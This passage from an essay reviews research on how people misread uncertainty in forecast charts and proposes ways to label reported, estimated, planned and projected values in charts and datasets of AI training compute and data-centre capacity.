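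The researchers then tried to prevent the mistake. In different versions, they drew the bracket with broken lines, blurred the ends of the range, moved the key inside the forecast, or replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure. People kept making the error at about the same rate in most versions. It almost disappeared only when the researchers removed the drawing and gave the range in words and numbers, which 94% of participants understood correctly.

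Experts make similar mistakes. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters misread a map of the chance of rain because they thought stronger colours meant heavier rain. People also misread forecasts given in words. When researchers in Germany asked people what a 30% chance of rain meant, most chose rain in 30% of the area or rain for 30% of the time.

The people who misread the bracket took it for the day's high and low because that is what weather sites usually show. On a compute chart, readers might take a vertical bar from 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP above the year 2030 for the range from the smallest to the largest frontier model of that year, when it actually shows uncertainty about a single training run. The 36% figure probably doesn't carry over to compute charts, because it depends on how tempting the wrong reading is.

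The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's predicted path. The cone widens because the path is harder to predict further ahead, but many people think it means the storm will grow. In an experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw the cone inferred that damage would increase over time, while people who saw a single predicted path did not. Drawing many possible paths reduces this error but introduces a smaller one, because people expect more damage if one of the lines happens to cross their location. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, link such readings to the parts of a display that attract the most attention. The band around a compute projection also widens with time, so a reader could wrongly conclude that future models will vary more in size.

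### Forecasts next to past data

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) used charts with the same basic layout as a compute projection. Each showed wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour, with a shaded band covering the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Across three experiments, 923 participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with a high risk of wildfire. They lost a little of their bonus if they switched the circuit off, and more if they left it on and the wind then passed 50 miles an hour.

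In the first experiment, with 296 people, some charts had a caption that gave the forecasters' confidence as high or low. The low-confidence caption made participants less decisive, so they switched off more often when 25% of the simulated outcomes crossed the limit and less often when 50% or 75% did. The high-confidence caption barely changed their decisions, except when 95% of the outcomes crossed. So people who saw no caption acted much as if the forecasters were confident. If readers of compute charts do the same, they will treat a projection without caveats as a confident forecast.

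However, the participants had read detailed instructions and answered questions to check their understanding, preparation that someone who sees a compute chart on social media doesn't get. Every chart also separated the past from the forecast in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether that separation helps.

The band shows random variation that the forecasting model takes into account, while the caption gives the forecasters' confidence, which covers doubts about the model itself. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of temperature forecasts, found that people used both when making decisions, but that the visible spread had the larger effect. On a compute chart, the band often reflects only how precisely past data determine the growth rate, and the larger doubt, whether the trend will last, tends to appear in a caption. Readers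 may therefore give more weight to the smaller uncertainty.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) compared current and projected figures directly, though in text rather than charts, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They gave 2,309 people in Britain a figure for average daily deaths from COVID-19. Some read that the past week's average was about 555, and others that the coming week's average was expected to be about 591. Those given no other information about uncertainty rated the projected figure 3.99 on a seven-point scale of uncertainty and the current figure 3.72. Participants trusted both numbers about equally.

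People see a projected number as only slightly less certain than an observed one. The gap might be wider for compute, because a projection for 2030 is for a date years away, while the death figure was for only a week ahead. But it might also be narrower, because most readers have no experience of how far compute projections tend to miss, whereas people in Britain in May 2020 were hearing about deaths every day.

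### One forecast or several

A chart can show uncertainty as one shaded band or as several separate forecasts. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in experiments with 2,549 people. In the first of two experiments, 1,200 Californians rated the risk of COVID-19 to themselves and others before and after seeing one of 16 charts of deaths in their state. Some charts had no forecast, some had a single forecast with or without a band, and others had forecasts from several models. The vertical axis showed either weekly deaths or the running total.

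The choice of axis had the largest effect. Charts of running totals raised the risk ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, while charts of weekly figures changed them little. Weekly deaths were falling at the time, but a running total can only rise or stay flat. The line in Poleg's chart of record training runs also can only rise or stay flat, so readers may think growth was steadier than it was.

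The type of forecast had smaller effects, which are hard to interpret. Charts with forecasts from all the available models raised the average rating by 0.14 points, but charts with no forecast raised it by 0.13. A band meant to contain half of the outcomes left the average almost unchanged. The ratings had no correct answer, so we can't tell from them which chart people understood best. Reading about future compute also involves nothing close to the fear of catching a disease.

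Showing several forecasts makes disagreement between models visible, but readers may trust the chart somewhat less. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) studied both trust and how well people predicted trends, with 1,299 participants according to Northeastern University's page on the paper. Fygenson and colleagues report that people in that study trusted summary displays, such as a single band, more than several forecasts at once.

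People can also read meaning into accidental features of a chart with multiple forecast lines. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues observed people relying on features such as the points where lines crossed or the caps at their ends. A reader of a compute chart with three scenarios might similarly attach importance to where a line stops, though this is often just the edge of the chart.

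### Logarithmic axes and exponential growth

Most compute charts use a logarithmic axis, which many people misread. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. They asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more. The published regression results imply that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, the figures were 92% and 10%.

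Ten per cent is far worse than guessing. Many participants probably compared vertical distances as though the axis were linear, but on a logarithmic axis a larger increase can take up less height. On a logarithmic chart of training compute, for example, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is taller than the step from GPT-4 to Grok 4, although by the usual estimates the second step added about 23 times as many FLOP as the first.

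The logarithmic group also made worse predictions of the death toll a week later. About 64% of their guesses fell outside the reasonable range given by a standard statistical model, compared with 53% in the linear group, and their guesses tended to be higher. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that a logarithmic axis helped people predict where growth was heading.

The likely reason is that the two experiments used differently shaped curves. In the second experiment, growth was exponential, so participants who saw the logarithmic axis only had to extend a straight line. US deaths in April 2020 were no longer growing at a constant rate, so the curve on the logarithmic axis was bending.

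Readers of a compute chart can therefore probably extend a steady trend quite well but still badly misjudge the amounts. The ease of extending the line might even make a projection seem more certain than it is. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear axis as the default for the general public, but compute varies too widely for one. Readers of compute charts may have more technical training than the people in this experiment, but Romano and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts had trouble with logarithmic graphs.

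It is less clear whether the axis changes people's opinions. Romano and colleagues report that it affected views on closing businesses and wearing masks. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi, Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in Canada. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because in the simplest comparison by Romano and colleagues, the two groups hardly differed in their views on these policies. Clear differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' other answers, including whether they had understood the graph. Because the axis affected understanding, that adjustment can distort the comparison.

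People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, and the wording of the question affects by how much. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment with an imaginary disease that would reach about 1 million cases in 30 days. When participants knew the growth rate, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000 cases. When they knew the doubling time instead, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. When other participants estimated how long the disease would take to reach 1 million cases, the median answer was correct whether they knew the growth rate or the doubling time.

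Compute grows over years rather than days, but its growth also compounds, so readers could easily underestimate future compute. They might find it easier to judge when the trend would pass 1e28 FLOP than how large a training run would be in 2030 on that trend.

### Dashed, blurred and sketchy marks

Chart-makers often draw projections as dashed lines, and people seem to like this convention. In *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose a style for uncertain data. About 68% of the responses favoured dashes over blurred, grey or sketchy lines, mainly because dashes were easy to notice. In *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization*, Sterzik, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2023) let 18 people draw uncertain data however they liked, but without colour. Participants used dashes 113 times,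 varied line width 77 times and used blur only twice, perhaps because blur is hard to draw.

But the participants in both studies knew that the lines were meant to show uncertainty. Readers who don't know this may interpret them differently. In another experiment, Boukhelifa and colleagues showed people diagrams, such as family trees and rail maps, in which some of the lines were sketchy. Only 11.7% of people's written explanations related to uncertainty. When people chose from a list of meanings instead, 22% picked uncertainty for sketchy lines and 22.6% for blurred ones.

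The researchers didn't test how people interpret dashes without an explanation. Joslyn and Savelli's temperature forecasts suggest that people need one, since broken lines didn't reduce the misreadings. This is compatible with the popularity of dashes, because people can prefer a style that they wouldn't understand without an explanation.

Unlike a family tree, a compute chart shows time on its horizontal axis, so a line that continues past today's date can't be a record of past models, whatever readers think the dashes mean. This clue is weaker on an old chart, where some of the projected dates have since passed. It also doesn't help readers interpret the marks for past models. If a chart-maker blurs the dot for Grok 4 because its compute is an outsider's estimate, readers can't learn the reason from the dot's position.

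Boukhelifa and colleagues found that readers could clearly distinguish only about three levels of dashing and four of blur, so a chart with many levels of confidence would be hard to read. Finer levels may also add little. In the wind experiments, Fygenson and colleagues found that medium confidence often affected decisions about as much as high confidence.

Some styles also have unwanted meanings. Fygenson and colleagues marked low confidence with a dark fog around the forecast band. People associated the fog more with danger and less with uncertainty than they did small blurred icons below the chart. A scale from red through yellow to green also made people think of danger. That may be useful in a wildfire warning, but on a compute chart, readers might think a red dot means that the model is dangerous rather than that the number is unreliable.

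### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Authors may leave out ranges for fear of making their numbers look unreliable. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty has this effect. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first online experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

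Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the single figure and 4.31 with a range, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the vague sentence, it fell to 3.51. A larger study by Kerr and colleagues in 2020, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, found that numerical ranges did lower trust, but by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.26 for the vague sentence. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who had produced the number.

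Results elsewhere are less consistent. Kerr and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number did. The results may differ because that experiment asked about scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the people behind a particular figure.

Ranges for future compute are far wider than most of those in the trust experiments. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the central figure, while the top of Epoch AI's 2022 range for the largest training run of 2030 is nearly 600 times the bottom. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, readers judged the number about equally uncertain, possibly because they didn't know what counted as a wide range. They might well react differently to a range as wide as Epoch AI's.

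The trust experiments also used text, and charts may affect trust differently. *Vistrust* (2023), a study of charts about COVID-19 and crop disease, found that complex charts can lower trust and that trust depends heavily on the topic. Readers might therefore trust a compute chart crowded with bands, symbols and notes less than a simple range given in a sentence.

Some loss of trust is also appropriate when the evidence for a number is weak. For example, the compute figure for GPT-4 rests on a leak, so readers who trust it less after learning this understand it better.

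## How should projected values be labelled?

Epoch AI's June 2026 page on the largest AI data centres is a good model for labelling projections. Some of the sites were already running and others were still under construction, so the chart combined observed and projected values, as a chart of past and future training runs does. Every row in the table behind the chart belongs to a named series. "Observed frontier" covers sites that had held the record for computing capacity, and "Future frontier" covers sites that Epoch AI expected to take it next. The trend line and its prediction interval have their own series, so anyone who downloads the table can separate the data from the extrapolation.

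Epoch AI fitted its trend of 3.3 times growth a year only to past records, excluding the five future ones. The trend line ends in April 2028, about as far after June 2026 as the first data point is before it. No statistical rule guarantees that a projection of that length is reliable, but the limit prevents anyone from extrapolating two years of data to 2040.

The page also gives error factors. For a record-holding site, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the opening date to be within three months. Meta's Prometheus site held the record in late May 2026 with the equivalent of 760,000 H100 chips, so the 80% range is about 580,000 to 990,000. Readers need these factors because an "observed" capacity is usually an estimate rather than a count of chips. For most sites, Epoch AI inferred capacity from the efficiency of the chips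 that the owner usually buys and the power supply, which it estimated from satellite images, permits and public statements.

The chart's shaded band is a 90% prediction interval from the regression, and by April 2028 its upper edge is a little more than twice its lower edge. Epoch AI also refitted the trend 1,000 times with random errors added to the capacities and dates, and most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. From June 2026 to April 2028, the lower rate would multiply capacity by about 4.6 and the higher rate by about 20. The band is therefore too narrow to cover all the uncertainty, and readers can tell only because Epoch AI described both calculations.

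The main flaw is that the labels went out of date. A copy of the page from 16 November 2026 still lists two "future" records, dated 21 June and 1 July 2026. The second is Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. By November, Epoch AI's own dashboard listed Colossus 2 as operating with the equivalent of 1.5 million. Anyone relying on the series name would have thought the world's largest known AI data centre was still only planned. The label "planned as of June 2026" would have stayed correct.

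### Codes that statistical offices use

Statistical offices often publish past and future values side by side and have standard codes to tell them apart. The *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) from SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics, assigns E to an estimated value, F to a forecast, and P to a provisional value, which the agency almost certainly expects to revise. In this list, as in the four statuses for training compute, an estimate is never a value for the future.

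The list also separates estimates made by the organisation that supplies the data (E) from those a receiving organisation makes to fill a gap (I). Epoch AI worked out a figure for Grok 4 because xAI hadn't published one, so the closest code would be I.

SDMX's codes would need two changes to work for AI data. First, they need a code for planned values, such as the capacity of a half-built data centre. Second, a missing code should mean that the value's status is unknown, which SDMX has had a separate code for since November 2025. SDMX lets users assume that a value without a code is "normal", meaning that the source is confident in it, but in a dataset of frontier models such a value is more likely to be an outsider's guess.

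More than one code can apply to the same value. According to SDMX, for example, a value may be an estimate and also follow a change in method. Such cases are awkward because the code list, for historical reasons, mixes several kinds of information. In January 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, split its own flags into one list for status and another for confidentiality. A compute dataset should likewise have separate columns for a value's status and its reliability.

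Eurostat's *Tutorial:Symbols and abbreviations* (2024) warns that too many flags in a table can make readers miss the main pattern. Eurostat says forecasts should always be flagged, but doubts that estimates always need to be. It also says flags should carry over into totals, so if one country's figure is flagged as an estimate, the EU total should be too. Similarly, a projection that starts from Grok 4 should have a note saying that its starting point is an estimate.

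The International Monetary Fund (IMF) marks the boundary between actual data and estimates in two ways. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2025), a guide to its economic database, shaded cells on screen contain staff estimates and unshaded cells contain actual data. Downloaded files would lose the shading, so they include a column with the last year of actual data. In the IMF's *Report for Selected Countries and Subjects* (2021), this column is headed "Estimates Start After".

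A single cut-off year works for a country's GDP, where the actual data usually stop at one point. Each training compute value needs its own status label, because a newer figure can be reported while an older one is estimated, as with Apertus (2025) and GPT-4 (2023). The IMF's shading also covers both estimates for recent years and forecasts for several years ahead, so readers have to use the date to tell them apart.

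Official statisticians also have a way to keep old values after a revision. Normally the new figure replaces the old one, which is lost, but Eurostat's *Vintages* describes a database that stores each series as it stood on its release date. If projections were stored this way, readers could look up what Epoch AI expected of Colossus 2 in June 2026 and compare it with what happened, even after the table had been updated.

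### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in the 1990s to show how uncertain its economic forecasts were. Coloured bands spread out from the central forecast, and each band shows how likely the outcome is to fall within it. The Bank based the fan's initial width on its past forecast errors, and its Monetary Policy Committee then used its judgement to widen, narrow or tilt the fan.

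*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended abolishing the charts. Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had watched the committee at work and concluded that its adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data. He thought they gave a false sense of precision. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the media rarely showed them. He wanted the Bank to publish its record of past errors, describe the main risks in words and present alternative scenarios.

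The bands may have been more accurate than this criticism suggests. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the fans for inflation were relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should. The fans for economic growth were less well calibrated. Bernanke could still be right about how the committee chose the widths, even if some of them turned out to be reasonable.

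The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of Bernanke's recommendations. In November 2025, its governor introduced a new format with detailed scenarios alongside the central projection (Bailey, 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines how its earlier forecasts performed. In April 2026, with the Iran war making the outlook unusually uncertain, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026).

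People who project training compute have a much shorter record of forecast errors than the Bank, so they have even more reason to explain where a band comes from. They can also publish their past errors. For example, a chart with a new Epoch AI projection could show how far the 2022 projection fell below the estimate for Grok 4.

Bernanke also discussed conditional forecasts, the economists' equivalent of projections. The Bank's central forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, even when the committee expected something else. Bernanke urged the committee to be "exceptionally clear" about such conflicts. Anyone who quotes a feasibility estimate for 2030 should state its conditions just as clearly.

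### Italics and "planned" labels in AI research

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) has an appendix table listing the cost, compute and approximate date of training runs for seven generations of models, from GPT-2 to an imagined GPT-8. Predicted entries are in italics, and most of their dates also have question marks. This method is simple and shows the distinction in the table itself.

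But the italics cover several kinds of claim. Belfield based the predictions on both cost trends and companies' investment plans, so planned and projected values look the same. The main text calls a run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 "possible", following Epoch AI's feasibility study, but the appendix lists it among the predictions.

A projection named after an unreleased model can also be misread once that model is released. The GPT-5 column contains a predicted training run of 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP in 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, so a reader could easily mistake the prediction for an estimate of the actual model. "Next generation, predicted in September 2024" would be a safer heading.

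Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers has one column for status, such as "Planned", and another for certainty. A $200 billion campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering is "Planned" and "Unlikely", while a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is "Planned" and "Likely". The two columns are useful because companies often announce projects they may never finish.

The Abu Dhabi entry also combines an announced figure with an estimated one. The site's backers announced 5 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of 20 million H100s by guessing how efficient chips would be in 2030, the expected completion date. In its note, Epoch AI calls the result "a very rough estimate". The status "planned" applies to the campus, but readers also need to know how Epoch AI got the H100 figure.

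These labels have gone out of date too. In a copy from 3 December 2026, an Oracle cluster of 131,072 chips is still dated "Planned 2025", with a note that Oracle may never build it. The same copy lists the second phase of Colossus 2 as planned, with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. That is slightly less than the site's operating capacity in Epoch AI's November dashboard.

### What to record for each value

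A complete label has six parts:

- **Status:** reported, estimated, planned or projected. For a projected value, add whether it is a projection, a forecast or a feasibility estimate.
- **As-of date:** kept separate from the date that the value refers to.
- **Source:** who produced the number, which may not be the person or website that passed it on.
- **Method:** a few words on how they got it, such as "chip-hours" or "trend since 2020".
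- **Interval and its type:** the range, its probability, and whether it covers the trend line, a single future value or the author's own uncertainty about a past one.
- **Condition:** any assumption that would change the number substantially if it were wrong.

The table applies these to seven values from earlier sections.

| Value | Status | As of | Source and method | Interval and type | Condition |
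|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus training run, 2025: 6.7e24 FLOP | Reported | 2025 | Hernández-Cano and colleagues; operations added up layer by layer | None needed | None |
| GPT-4 training run, released in 2023: 2.1e25 FLOP | Estimated | November 2026 | Epoch AI; leaked chip count and running time | 6.8e23 to 6.5e26; 90%, from the confidence grade | The leak is roughly right |
| Prometheus data centre, May 2026: 760,000 H100-equivalents | Estimated | June 2026 | Epoch AI; power supply and typical chips | 580,000 to 990,000; 80%, by judgement | Meta uses the chips that Epoch AI assumed |
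| Hyperion data centre, January 2028: 3.7 million H100-equivalents | Planned | June 2026 | Epoch AI; construction plans and expected chips | None given; less certain than for past sites | Meta builds on schedule |
| Largest training run, 2030: 4.7e28 FLOP | Projected (projection) | 2022 | Epoch AI; past trends with a gradual slowdown | 5.1e26 to 3e29; simulated range for the trend | Growth gradually returns to its slower pre-2010 rate |
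| Largest feasible training run, 2030: 2e29 FLOP | Projected (feasibility estimate) | August 2024 | Epoch AI; limits from power, chips, data and latency | 2e28 to 2e30; 80%, for power at many sites only | A developer chooses to pay for it |
| Largest model, 2028: 240 trillion total parameters | Projected (projection) | 2026 | Nesov; compute, sparsity and available data | None given; 75 trillion at a sparsity of 8 | 2e28 FLOP, a sparsity of 30 and 200 trillion unique tokens |

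The two compute figures for 2030 differ by a factor of four, but they don't contradict each other, because one is a projection and the other a feasibility estimate. Without those labels, a reader might average them or assume the newer one is a correction.

Nesov gave no interval for the parameter count, and anyone who reuses the number shouldn't invent one. The table instead includes the result at a different sparsity, which is more informative.

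### Applying the labels

On a chart, the style of each mark can show the status of the value. Filled circles could stand for reported values, hollow circles for estimates, and hollow squares for planned values. A projection could be a dashed line with no dots, because readers tend to take a dot for a real model. Each kind of mark needs a label next to it, since the reader experiments give little reason to think people understand dashes or blurring without an explanation. A vertical line marked "Data as of 5 November 2026" shows where the record stops. Any fitted line should use only values from before that date.

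A feasibility estimate should be marked differently from a trend. A short horizontal bar labelled "feasible if a developer pays for it" would show 2e29 FLOP as a limit, whereas a dot on the trend line would suggest that a model trained with that much compute is expected.

In a table, every row should state the value's status in words. Colour or italics can repeat the status but shouldn't replace the words. If all the values have the same as-of date, it is enough to state the date once in a note below the table.

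In prose, the verb can do most of the work:

- **Reported:** "Apertus took 6.7e24 FLOP to train, according to its developers."
- **Estimated:** "Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP."
- **Planned:** "As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028."
- **Projected:** "If growth slowed as Epoch AI assumed in 2022, the largest run of 2030 would use about 4.7e28 FLOP."

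The common phrase "is projected to reach" is worse than any of these because it leaves out who made the projection and what they assumed. "Will reach" presents the projection as the writer's own prediction.

A data file should have a column for each part of the label, including one for each end of the interval. Here are two of the values above in CSV format, with the source, method and condition columns omitted to keep the lines short.

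```
item,date,value,unit,status,as_of,low,high,interval
Prometheus,2026-05-28,760000,H100e,estimated,2026-06,580000,990000,80% judgement
Hyperion,2028-01-01,3700000,H100e,planned,2026-06,,,none given
```

A simple automatic check would have caught the outdated entries in Epoch AI's data. Every time the file updates, a program can list each planned value whose date has passed. The program shouldn't change the status to "estimated" by itself, because the project may be late, smaller than expected or cancelled. Someone has to check what happened, enter the new status and date, and keep the old row in an archive.

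### Do the labels survive copying?

People print charts, crop them and paste them into slides, so authors should test whether the labels survive.

**Greyscale.** Colour alone often fails to separate projected from observed values in greyscale. A common formula for converting a colour to grey adds 29.9% of its red value, 58.7% of its green and 11.4% of its blue. With this formula, the standard blue and red in the popular charting program Matplotlib become 100 and 91 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Few readers could tell small dots in those two greys apart. A chart like Kumar and Manning's, with past data in blue and predictions in red, could therefore lose its only distinction between the two on a black-and-white printer. Filled and hollow circles would still look different.

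Labels for projected values should be inside the plot, so that they remain if someone crops out everything outside the axes, including the title, legend and caption. Aschenbrenner's chart of effective compute would lose its warning about rough estimates, which is in the caption. Someone may also copy only the right-hand half of a chart, so the word "projected" should be next to the line and not only at the point where the data end.

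Screen readers, which read text aloud for people who can't see the screen, can't read a dashed line in an image, so the image's text description has to give the status of the main values. For example, "Estimates up to Grok 4 in July 2025, then a projection to 2030" does this, while "Chart of training compute, 2012 to 2030" doesn't. In tables, screen readers usually read italics like any other text, so a listener wouldn't know which of Belfield's entries were predictions. Including the word "projected" in those cells avoids the problem.

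Exporting a table to CSV keeps its text and numbers but drops its formatting. Similarly, a plain-text version of Belfield's paper has lost most of the italics that mark predictions, although their meaning is still defined in the caption. The question marks after the dates remain because they are characters. Another table in the paper has no dates or question marks, so its entries for GPT-4 and GPT-8 look equally factual.

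Epoch AI's data-centre table keeps its series names when exported, but one series, "Other data centers", includes both past and future dates. If someone deletes the "Future frontier" rows to keep only sites that exist, the file will still contain a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with the equivalent of 2 million H100s, dated January 2028, which is larger than any site in operation. The November copy also contains a site called "TEST for cooling quantities", whose capacities and dates match those of a Google site in Omaha, so adding up all the sites would count Omaha twice. Giving every row a status would solve the problem of mixed dates, but the duplicate site would only be found by checking the data.

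### Don't labels clutter a chart?

Of the six pieces of information, the chart itself needs only the status, the as-of date and the interval of any projection. The rest can go in the data file or in a table under the chart. Showing all six beside every dot would make the chart unreadable, and Eurostat's warning about excessive flags also applies here.

Labelling only the exceptions also helps. Epoch AI's list of training runs above 1e25 FLOP has figures for 28 models, of which at most eight could count as reported. A single line in the chart, such as "Hollow circles are Epoch AI estimates", could cover the other 20 or more. If the chart is still crowded, the author can drop some model names before dropping the marks that show which figures are estimates.

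Some people object that the distinction between projected and observed values is artificial, because past values are estimates too. Official data have the same weakness, and the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the IMF may still revise figures marked as "actual". An estimate of a past value can also be less certain than a projection. Taken literally, the grade Epoch AI gave its GPT-4 estimate allows a range in which the highest value is nearly 1,000 times the lowest, while in its 2022 projection for 2025 the highest value was less than seven times the lowest.

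That is a good reason to show intervals for past values, but estimates of past values still differ from projections. GPT-4's training run used a definite amount of compute, which OpenAI could publish. The compute for a run that hasn't started is not yet fixed, because companies can still change the run's size or cancel it. An estimate can also help to establish a trend, while a projection made from that trend adds no evidence for it.

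The example also shows that readers can't rank values by reliability from their status. "Estimated" sounds more reliable than "projected", and readers may rely on the word if they see no range. An author with room for only one number besides the value should usually give the size of the likely error.

### When are separate panels better?

A projection can share axes with past data when both measure the same quantity and the aim is to compare the projection with the trend. When the quantities differ, as with data centres and training runs, separate panels are better. The planned capacity of Meta's Hyperion data centre is a number of chips, so plotting it on a chart of training runs requires guessing how Meta will use them. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the run would use about 1.3e28 FLOP. With a tenth of the chips, it would use 1.3e27. A dot at either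 value would look like a planned training run, although Meta has announced only a data centre.

Panels also help on a linear axis, where a projection of 2e29 FLOP would squeeze every past model into the bottom of the chart. The left panel could show past runs, up to 5e26 FLOP, and the right one the projections. Their scales would differ by a factor of hundreds, so both panels should display their scale prominently, and the right one should repeat Grok 4 as a reference point. For readers comfortable with logarithmic axes, a single log-scale chart is simpler.

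A third use is to separate different kinds of claim about the same year. If a chart shows a trend projection, a forecast and a feasibility estimate for 2030, readers may take them for three opinions about the most likely outcome. Small panels with the same vertical axis would keep the numbers comparable, and each could have a heading such as "If the trend continues" or "What a developer could build". Every panel should show the last observed value, with the same mark and as-of date, so that someone who copies one panel can still see where the data end.
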